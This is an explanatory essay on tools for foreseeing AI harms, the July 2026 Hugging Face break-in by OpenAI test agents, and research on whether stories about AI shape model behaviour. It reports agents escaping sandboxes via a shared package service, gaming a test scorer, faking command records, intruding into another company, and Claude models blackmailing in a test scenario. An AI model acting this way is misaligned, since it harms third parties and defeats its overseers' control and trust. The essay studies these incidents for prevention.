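Other researchers have built software that suggests possible harms directly. AHA!, which Buçinca and colleagues described in 2023, takes a planned use of an AI system and generates examples of how its failures could hurt different people. According to Wang and colleagues, its developers evaluated it through interviews with responsible AI researchers. Interviews can show whether experts find the examples useful, but not whether the tool helps designers foresee more harms.

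Farsight, which Wang and colleagues developed at Google, builds on AHA! and works inside the tool where a designer writes a prompt, the instructions for a language model. It compares the prompt with more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database and shows the most similar ones. A language model then proposes a tree of ways people might use the product, the people each use would affect, and the harms they might suffer. Designers can edit and extend the tree. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, shows the incident reports and some examples but not the tree.

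In the main study, 42 Google employees first spent up to ten minutes listing possible harms of an email summariser. They then used Farsight, Farsight Lite or a written guide based on existing methods while working on software that detects abusive language. Finally, they listed harms of an article summariser without help.

| Tool used in the middle task (14 people each) | Average change in harms listed without help |
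|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

The designers also changed how they looked for harms. At first, most started from technical faults, such as a wrong summary. After using Farsight, more started from a person and a situation, and they more often traced how one harm could lead to another. For example, Farsight suggested that employers might use software to screen job applicants for abusive language. One participant realised that the software could wrongly reject people from under-represented groups, which would undermine the company's efforts to hire them.

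Seven raters, including four who co-wrote the paper, judged how likely and how severe the harms were without knowing which tool had produced them. Their ratings showed no significant change in either. Wang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the harms stayed the same, but the raters barely agreed with one another (kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity), so they could easily have missed a real improvement or decline. The safest conclusion is that Farsight lengthened people's lists of harms, much as imagining that an event was certain lengthened people's lists in the 1989 study behind the premortem.

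### RiskLens

Farsight's users rated its incident reports below its other features, partly because many reports had little to do with their product. Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, try to choose more useful ones. Their system draws on 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of AI failures and controversies, and 10,443 products from the website Product Hunt. The first version works like this:

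1. GPT-4o, a language model, describes each product and incident with the same eight features, including the type of technology, the industry and the intended users.
2. A ranking model notes which features match and how similar the two descriptions are, and turns these into a relevance score between 0 and 1.
3. A language model takes the five highest-scoring incidents and writes a scenario showing how something similar could happen to the new product. It also suggests remedies, and RiskLens rates the risk's likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, which the user can change.

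The relevance score is:

score = σ(sum of the weights of matching features + 0.503 × text similarity + constant)

The function σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. Matching technology adds 1.178 to the total, and a matching industry adds 1.058. If the hospital with the ordering agent used RiskLens, these two features alone would rank the EchoLeak flaw in an office assistant slightly above a hospital's image software misreading an X-ray. That ranking seems right, since the hospital had overlooked the danger of a misleading email.

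The researchers set the weights by having GPT-4o rate the relevance of 50,000 pairs of products and incidents. Using 50 products that were not in the ranking model's training data, they compared RiskLens with a simpler method that uses only text similarity. GPT-4o picked the RiskLens result in 212 of 246 comparisons, or 86.2%. For an email marketing tool, RiskLens found a case of researchers using ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails, while the simpler method found one in which Amazon's Alexa had suggested a dangerous challenge to a user.

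A model trained to imitate GPT-4o's opinions has an advantage when GPT-4o is the judge. As a check, one author judged 50 of the pairs and a second verified the answers, which matched GPT-4o's in 86% of cases (kappa 0.71). This suggests that GPT-4o's preferences were mostly sensible, though outside judges would have been more convincing.

Tang and colleagues also tested 150 later products, from November 2024 to June 2026, and RiskLens won 128 of the comparisons (85.3%). The result shows that the ranking still worked for newer products, even though the share classed as autonomous agents had risen from 1% to 18%. It doesn't show that the recommended incidents predicted what later went wrong with those products.

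In the user study, 21 people with AI experience drew a diagram of how they would assess a product's risks, used RiskLens, and revised the diagram if their approach had changed. They rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and clarity. But they were judging their own work, and the study had no control group, so an hour of reading about AI failures might have had the same effect. Seven participants chose the invented scenarios and the suggested remedies as the most helpful combination, while six preferred all the features together. One found a scenario "a little bit disconnected" from the incident it was based on.

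In response to participants' comments, Tang and colleagues added 13 features, such as vulnerable groups, existing safeguards and the country's laws. GPT-4o, the judge, then rated RiskLens better in 91.4% of comparisons, up from 86.2%. They had also rewritten the judge's criteria to reflect the same comments, so the increase doesn't show how much the recommendations themselves improved.

### Who should do the imagining

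A model can suggest harms for thousands of products in the time a team needs to discuss one. Zhao and colleagues worry that people who receive a ready-made list will rely on the software's judgement and have more trouble recognising problems themselves. They call their method "human-centered" because participants decide what counts as a harm and describe it in their own words.

The contrast is weaker than it seems because the participants, like Farsight's users, extended a model's ideas. GPT-4o had to write down a potential harm and a way for the product to fail before it could help create a story, and a language model also played the experts.

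Zhao and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 150 participants simulated by a language model. The entropies were lower, at 1.841, 2.208 and 3.159, but rose in the same order. If software can produce the same pattern, a wider range of answers is not good evidence that a person has thought more deeply.

Farsight provides better evidence on this dispute because its users worked without it afterwards. They listed more harms than they had before using it, so one session did not make them dependent on it. Months of use might make designers dependent, especially if they stopped trying to think of harms before opening the tool. The RiskLens study can't settle this either, because participants did not assess a second product on their own.

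An AI can also be one participant among several. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a tool for an online whiteboard that prompts a language model to act as a member of the group and propose one specific risk in under ten words. The model is also instructed to give concrete details of how the harm would come about, though so few words leave little room for them. It must choose from six categories, including discrimination, misinformation and malicious use, and the saline accident doesn't fit easily into any of them. A team could get around this by writing its own list, as in a premortem, before consulting the tool.

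### A test against later incidents

None of these experiments compared the imagined harms with later failures. In a proper test, researchers would randomly assign product teams before launch to work with stories, with software or with neither, and seal each team's dated list of imagined harms. After two years, judges who didn't know which method each team had used would compare the lists with what had gone wrong.

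The test would need to be very large. Suppose one product in 20 has a documented failure within two years, and that stories raise the share of failures that teams foresee from 30% to 45%. Researchers would need about 160 failures in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which means about 3,200 products per group. They would also need to record what each team changed, because if a team foresees a fault and fixes it in time, the failure never happens and a count of failures would miss the useful prediction.

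A cheaper test could use events that have already happened, as the torpedo experiment did. Tang and colleagues have separated 346 incidents up to October 2024 from 1,688 that they added for the following 20 months. Designers or software could write accident scenarios for the older products using only the first group, and judges could count how many of the later failures appeared in the scenarios. Any language model involved would have to predate the later incidents, or it might reproduce them from its training data.

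## An investigated AI incident: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Invented accidents can already be compared with one real incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Both companies investigated, and so did a team of outside researchers, who could read the agents' written reasoning and their messages to one another.

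### From a note to a break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from the internet and from other agents. But the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages.

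In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI traces the incident to training runs in May. On 12 May, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the service became a message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to get onto the internet, and one of OpenAI's teams had noticed some of this activity.

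- **27 June** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and find the message board, but the on-call team advises that the run need not stop.
- **4–7 July** The agents' heavy use crashes the package service. OpenAI discovers that agents have gained an administrator's powers there, replaces the service and resumes testing.
- **8 July** Agents find another way to leave messages and get back onto the internet.
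- **10 July** An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials exposed online and posts them on the board.
- **11–13 July** Agents use credentials and software flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems. They copy private data, including four code repositories, before Hugging Face locks them out.
- **16 July** Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
- **20 July** OpenAI traces it to its own agents, and announces this the next day.
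- **26 August** OpenAI publishes its report. So do METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI says that in early July its incident-response leaders did not realize that the message board existed or why it mattered, although staff had found it a week earlier.

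Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) already attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, but it took records from both companies to connect it with OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's engineers, who recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. Their count starts on 9 July because it includes the agents' route through other companies' systems.

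### How the outside investigators worked

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood. The three investigators had the contents of the main message board and, by the end, about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

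On their first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gap, and OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit. To check that set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

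They used the extra transcripts to correct some of their mistakes. They had taken "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing on the board, for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that organised much of the work. A novelist can't make this kind of mistake, because the novelist decides what the name means.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so the investigators relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. This used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The model made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. It left a large amount of data out of one draft chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once failed to make clear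 that an agent had acted maliciously.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. About 5% of the agents ran on it. Nearly all the rest ran on an internal research model, which the investigators could not question or rerun because OpenAI had since locked it away. They found no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed.

The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain a false record of what a command did. The fakes the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but a more skilful fake would have been harder to find.

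OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July, while the investigators' report gives 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour and reasoning. It excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could remove any non-public information and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning.

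### What the agents were looking for

About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the others had little chance to join. Among 533 agents already established on the board, over 90% took part.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board. A story would probably leave out the other agents, as the saline report left out the days when nothing went wrong. The outside investigators also said little about them, because they received transcripts only from agents that showed signs of involvement.

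Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answer to any ExploitGym task. They could have passed by submitting these answers, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an answer was obtained. But the agents had concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check this, so they spent days trying to fool it.

This changes the apparent motive for the attack. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer. They had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

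| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts at the tasks | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents gave several reasons. The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of them, and solutions or records of other attempts were the main reason for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely, and written reasoning isn't always reliable. Still, anyone writing up the incident in July would probably have given the wrong main motive.

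### Impossible tasks and silent agents

One popular explanation is that many ExploitGym tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% were. The investigators repeated that estimate, and a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a post about the findings on the forum LessWrong, credited it to the investigators. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, had never been solved by any model. OpenAI's figure may be lower because its scorer accepted correct answers however an agent had found them, so an agent could pass an "impossible" task by another route.

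The explanation fits the evidence well in any case. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700:

(93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

But the impossible tasks may not be the whole cause. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board, and an agent with an unsolvable task has reason to keep working.

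The other claim is that hardly any agent considered telling a human. The outside investigators searched all their transcripts and found three to six agents that did, fewer than one in 200. None of them told anyone. One reasoned that it was not its task to report exposed credentials, and others saw no way to reach anybody. A simple reporting channel might therefore have helped, but probably not much, because so few agents considered reporting.

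Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. The agent that had found the Hugging Face credentials later vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access).

### What earlier stories contained

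Two stories from earlier in 2026 resemble these events more closely than the CSET accidents do. *The Terrarium* (Biddulph, 2026), published on 26 March, imagines a society of AI agents that earn credits by solving mathematical problems and shut down when their credits run out. The agents find work and companions through a job board. A post by Steven McCulloch, apparently from February, includes a short story about swarms of rogue agents that must make money to stay alive.

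The table sets six findings beside the stories.

| Finding | In an earlier story? | Record needed to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents under test broke into another company | Partly. *AI 2027*'s safety team finds that Agent-2 could probably hack into other servers | Logs and credentials from both companies |
| Agents meant to be isolated found one another and divided up the work | Partly. *The Terrarium*'s agents cooperate, but in a society designed for it | The message board |
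| They mainly wanted to understand the scorer | Partly. CSET's Optimizr defeats the purpose of its goal, but doesn't study how anyone measures it | The agents' written reasoning |
| The check they tried to fool did not exist | Apparently not | OpenAI's settings for the test |
| Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others | Yes, in *The Terrarium*, according to one reader | Messages matched with transcripts |
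| Staff saw a warning and let the system run | Yes. The dispatchers in CSET's "Ambulance chaos" do the same | OpenAI's alerts and the response to them |

*AI 2027* also gives a cause that OpenAI partly confirmed. In the story, Agent-4 becomes misaligned because its developer mainly rewards success. When OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved, it found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating. One agent, told to recreate software it could not see, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received full credit. Cheating became more common as training went on.

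Agent-4, however, schemes against the company itself, and the investigators found very little sign of such scheming at OpenAI. The agents often wrote about getting past automatic checks but rarely, and only weakly, about deceiving people. This fits Christiano's view that the agents had no ambition to take over.

The real investigators could also read the OpenAI agents' reasoning, which was still mostly in English, though clipped and full of jargon. Characters in two of the stories can't do this, because the agents in *The Terrarium*, like Agent-3 and Agent-4, reason in neuralese, which people can't read. Without readable reasoning, the real investigators would have had the messages and actions but much less evidence of why agents joined the attack.

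### Foresight or hindsight

In the discussion of the report, a LessWrong moderator argued that people had predicted this kind of behaviour long ago, but admitted to having made no accurate predictions of details such as agents recruiting others to sacrifice themselves. Cotra, one of the investigators, titled her personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

The table supports the moderator at the level of broad categories, but this kind of success is easy to achieve. By 2021 Arnold and Toner could already cite real systems that had gamed their objectives and real operators who had trusted a machine too much. A story that repeats a known pattern will probably match some later incident, especially if readers can choose from many stories. Suppose each of the twelve CSET accidents had a 10% chance of resembling any given incident by luck. The chance that at least one would is:

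1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72, or 72%

The same objection applies to the table, since its rows describe an incident that had already happened. A table whose rows came from the stories would include melted machines, a stolen model and agents that trade mathematical proofs for credits, and would show far fewer matches.

The stories also conflict. McCulloch expects an agent that is running out of computing budget to do anything to survive, including commit crimes. At OpenAI, some agents with little budget left agreed to risk or end their own runs so that others could learn about the scorer. If they had fought to keep running, readers could have said that McCulloch's story predicted the incident instead.

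The resemblance between *The Terrarium* and the incident is harder to dismiss as luck, because Biddulph published the story beforehand and the details they share are an odd combination. Another commenter on LessWrong noticed that agents in the story use emotional language to press others into sacrificing themselves, and target those with little budget left. At OpenAI, one agent urged another to "please honor commit" and run an experiment that would probably ruin the second agent's own task, because the result would help hundreds. Still, Biddulph drew on ideas that were already circulating, and the commenter made the connection only after the incident. Nobody seems to have listed in advance which parts of the story they expected to come true.

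A more practical question is whether the stories would have helped the people running ExploitGym. "Ambulance chaos" might have prompted OpenAI to decide beforehand who must stop a test when agents behave strangely, which would have mattered on 27 June. *AI 2027* might have prompted it to check whether agents could escape from their sandboxes. None of the stories would have directly alerted anyone to the unsolvable tasks or to the agents' mistaken belief about the scorer. Staff could have learned about the tasks from the test's creators.

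### What remains disputed

OpenAI's own report, however, says that the models tried to find or steal solutions at Hugging Face. The two reports came out on the same day, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's beforehand. The reports differ partly in emphasis, since most agents in the sample gave both reasons. But the difference matters for prevention, because restricting access to the answers would do little to stop agents that already have them and want to learn how the scorer works.

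The reports differ on smaller facts too. OpenAI says the agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while the outside investigators mention two that worked. Both could be true if most of the 14 had expired, but OpenAI also says the agent confirmed that the accounts had write access.

OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But its agents had been leaving one another notes since May. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* also reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software from its products. Air accident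 investigators have no equivalent of this test, but the outside investigators of this incident could not repeat it with the research model behind most of the attack.

Some critics object to calling the investigation "independent". One LessWrong commenter argued that no other industry would use the word for an inquiry in which the company under investigation could edit the report and decide whether to invite the investigators back. The objection is sound by the standards of Annex 13, which require an air accident authority to be free of outside interference. Wijk and colleagues admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected their judgement during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions and say they disclosed in the text anything important that OpenAI removed. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI twice let the investigators return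 for more data.

The agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the period after 13 July, when agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped it check what the models had done in its network, but it hired those advisers itself. It also remains unclear how the attack on Hugging Face ended. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a day before Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. The agents that stopped included all eleven that the investigators identified as the attack's main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process shut them down, but they don't know what it was, or how much further the agents would have got without it.

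## How invented accidents can mislead readers and AI models

Someone who invents an accident can answer every question about it, whereas the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to leave some questions open. The extra detail can make the invented story seem more likely than it is. Published stories may also affect AI models, because developers train them on text from the internet.

### Why a cause makes an accident seem likelier

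According to the conjunction rule, two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A hospital could run out of saline because its AI agent misread an email, but also because a factory closed or a clerk typed the wrong number. A saline shortage is therefore at least as likely as a saline shortage and a misread email together, whether or not the misreading causes the shortage.

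Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, a mistake they named the conjunction fallacy. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of the same suspension together with a Russian invasion of Poland. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high.

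The researchers found the same pattern with two other events, one of which they put to students:

| Event in 1983 | Added cause | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of relations (forecasters) | Russia invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in American oil consumption (forecasters) | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people in North America (students) | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

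Nobody in these tests contradicted themselves, because each person saw only one version. The forecasters asked only about a suspension may not have thought of Poland, much as mechanics overlooked the branches missing from a fault tree. If so, the longer version gave the other group useful information, and the lower estimate was the less careful of the two.

But people also make the mistake when they see both versions. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second option was chosen by 58%. When that option instead gave the age of a different man, Mr G., the share fell to 29%. About half of the errors therefore seem to have come from the link between age and heart attacks.

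Incident reports are full of such links. In another test, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. When one possible conclusion was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it as more likely than that he was a drug addict. When other students saw the same conclusion with a motive added, that he had killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive or cause tends to make an event seem more likely if it explains the event well, seems fairly likely and isn't the first thing people would think of. A good writer of incident reports would look for a root cause with the same qualities.

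Counting helps readers resist the effect. When the researchers asked what percentage of the men in the health survey fell into each group, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% of students made this mistake, and only 11% did if they first estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many such biases can be "made to disappear" in this way, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, though here some of the errors remained. A reader of the saline report could ask how many of 1,000 hospitals with ordering agents will run out of saline this year, and then how many of those will run out because of a misread email.

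### Single stories and classes of stories

The seven steps to war in Lewis's novel showed how quickly small doubts add up. For ten steps that are each 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is:

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11, or 11%

Tversky and Kahneman also describe an opposite error. People who judge probabilities by imagining scenarios tend to favour an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a careful plan. They neglect an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure, because each way looks too far-fetched to worry about.

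This gives writers of invented accidents a good reply to critics who call their plots improbable. A single story may be very unlikely while the class it belongs to is not. Suppose that 200 stories describe different ways for AI to cause a serious accident, that each has a 0.5% chance of happening within ten years, and that they are independent. The chance that at least one happens is:

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

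The result depends heavily on independence. Suppose instead that all 200 stories assume that AI agents will learn to hide their intentions from testers, and that this has a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, each story has a 2.5% chance, and if it is false, none can happen. Each story still has a 0.5% chance overall (0.2 × 0.025), but the chance of at least one is now:

0.2 × (1 − 0.975²⁰⁰) ≈ 0.20, or 20%

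A thousand more stories with the same assumption would not raise the figure above 20%. Stories of AI takeover often share assumptions, because their writers read one another and many imagine the same kind of capable but hurried developer. CSET's twelve accidents are probably closer to independent, since a skin-cancer app and a power station can fail for unrelated reasons.

The 0.5% could also be wrong. If the person who estimated it was misled by detail as much as the forecasters in Istanbul were, the true figure might be about 0.15%. The chance of at least one accident would then be 26%, even if the accidents were independent. It is safer to estimate the chance of the whole class first, from past accidents if there are any, and then use the stories to look for kinds of accident that the estimate left out.

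### Imagining an event

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely, even when no cause is given for it. In 1978 the psychologist John Carroll reported that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 US presidential election thought a Carter victory more likely than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. In 1982 Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found a similar effect for personal events, such as being arrested. In one experiment, householders who had imagined themselves using cable television were more than twice as likely to subscribe later as those who had only heard about its advantages.

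The effect seems to depend on how easy the event is to picture. In a 1985 experiment by Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, people who tried to imagine catching a disease with vague symptoms came to think it less likely. An AI that reasons in long lists of numbers is harder to picture than an empty saline store, so a story about such an AI might not have the same effect. These experiments also asked people to do the imagining themselves, which takes more effort than reading a story.

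Imagining how things could have turned out differently can make hindsight bias worse, although Markman and Dyczewski recommend it in *Mental Simulation*, a review of research on imagined pasts and futures. Sports fans who say their team would have won without an injury have explained the defeat, and given the injury, the defeat may now seem inevitable. Roese and Maniar found stronger hindsight bias when people used alternatives this way.

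An incident report does much the same when it concludes that the hospital would have noticed the shortage if it had kept up the weekly stock count. It would be better to keep every fact up to 3 March, including the missing stock count, and write a version without an accident. For example, the supplier might be surprised by the cancellation and phone the hospital.

In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, argued that people should not treat fiction as evidence, because an author chose the events. Yet people discuss *The Terminator* as though it were a documented case. Even those who reject its plot tend to start from it and adjust, so they leave a vast number of other possibilities unexamined.

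He is right about plots, but readers can check some other parts of a story. The F-22 computer failures behind "Ambulance chaos" really happened, and the arithmetic that makes a ruined chip factory score better than a working one is correct whether or not anyone builds Optimizr. Tversky and Kahneman also accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using scenarios as the main way to judge its probability.

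### How stories might affect AI models

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. They then post-train it to behave as a helpful assistant. If the model has learned from many accounts of AI systems deceiving people, telling it that it is an AI might lead it to predict deceptive text, and so produce it.

Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, calls this self-fulfilling misalignment. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), he argued that AI companies should test for the effect and act quickly if they find it. He also warned that training data could make models better at evading security and monitoring.

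Turner is less certain than his title suggests. He calls the idea "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He notes that much of the misbehaviour researchers have found closely matches earlier online predictions. This may be because the predictions were right, because researchers find only the behaviour they look for, or because the predictions helped to cause it. A science-fiction writer commenting on the article preferred the first explanation, arguing that an AI with almost any goal has reason to seek power and avoid being switched off.

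If a prediction can cause the behaviour it describes, a match between a story and a later incident is weaker evidence of the author's foresight. *The Terrarium* appeared less than seven weeks before OpenAI's agents began leaving one another notes, so it was probably too late to be in their training data, but older stories about scheming AI were early enough to be included.

### An experiment with four training mixtures

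Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models from scratch on different text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, which makes them far smaller than the leading models. The researchers used 500 billion tokens of general web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and better material. They compared four mixtures:

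- ordinary text, including whatever people had written about AI
- filtered text, with most discussion of AI and hostile non-human minds removed
- ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which AI systems behave badly
- ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents in which AI systems behave well

The invented documents included news articles, research papers, science fiction and summaries of film plots. Language models wrote nearly 15 million of them.

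For the test, each model answered 4,174 questions that described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, had written the questions from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In one passage of *AI 2027*, Agent-4 plans a successor loyal to itself. In the question based on that passage, the model had to choose between designing a successor faithful to the developers' goals and designing one secretly faithful to the model's own.

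The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per question. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so the researchers could use them to check whether any effect extended beyond the situations in the documents.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
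|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Added bad conduct | 51% | 40% |
| Added good conduct | 9% | 6% |

Thousands of documents describing bad conduct in nearly the same situation raised misaligned choices by only six percentage points, and did not raise them on the textbook questions. The researchers presented the answers in both orders, so a model that picked at random would also score 50%. The average therefore can't show whether the stories made the model favour betrayal or just made it less consistent in rejecting it.

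Examples of good conduct had a much larger effect, and that effect did spread. The documents often described an AI that considered the harmful action, rejected it and explained why. The filtered model's training data contained hardly any examples of an AI facing such a choice, which may be why removing bad examples helped less than adding good ones.

Filtering still produced a clear improvement, which suggests that existing writing about AI has some influence. But the filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining text, including general discussion of AI as well as stories of evil machines, so the 14-point improvement can't be credited to the loss of accident stories alone. The researchers could also afford only one training run for most mixtures, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance.

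### How much later training removes

Tice and colleagues then post-trained all four models on the same 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons between better and worse answers. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model made the misaligned choice 34% of the time and the good-conduct model 9%. The gap between them shrank from 36 points to 25, so most of the benefit remained.

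The harm from the bad-conduct documents did not last. After post-training, that model made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest that many bad examples early on may make the behaviour easier for later training to target. This is reassuring about old stories in pretraining data, but less so about stories introduced late, because bad-conduct text added near the end of pretraining could leave a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

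Later training can also weaken the effects of post-training. In a forum post with the same title, *Alignment Pretraining*, the team reports that after further training on harmless material, the models moved back towards their earlier rates of misaligned choices. A company that adapts a model to process insurance claims, for example, might unintentionally undo some of the model's safety training.

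All these results come from small models choosing between two written answers. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models could not carry out long tasks or use tools, and that they did not test reinforcement learning on difficult problems, a method leading companies now use. A model that picks the right written answer might still behave differently when it has access to a company's email.

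### Anthropic's explanation for blackmail

Anthropic tested its own models in a scenario where an AI with access to a company's email learns that it is about to be wiped and that the man responsible is having an affair. According to *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of runs, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (May 2026) traced the behaviour to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chat without tools. They believe that when the model had to act on its own, it treated the situation as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on expectations about AI characters from pretraining, which it "most likely learned" from science fiction. In a statement on X, Anthropic more bluntly blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested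 in self-preservation" (quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*).

In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that the model had learned good behaviour for the character of Claude and worse behaviour for AI in general.

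Researchers also trained models on invented stories about AI systems that behave well. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none involved blackmail. Training on a large collection of them, combined with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have), cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

This is good evidence that stories can change how a model behaves, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail. Examples of good behaviour might reduce blackmail wherever the model learned it. The model could have learned from crime novels, or from news about people, that someone with a damaging secret can be blackmailed. A more direct test would be to remove stories about hostile AI from the pretraining data, leave everything else unchanged and repeat the blackmail scenario.

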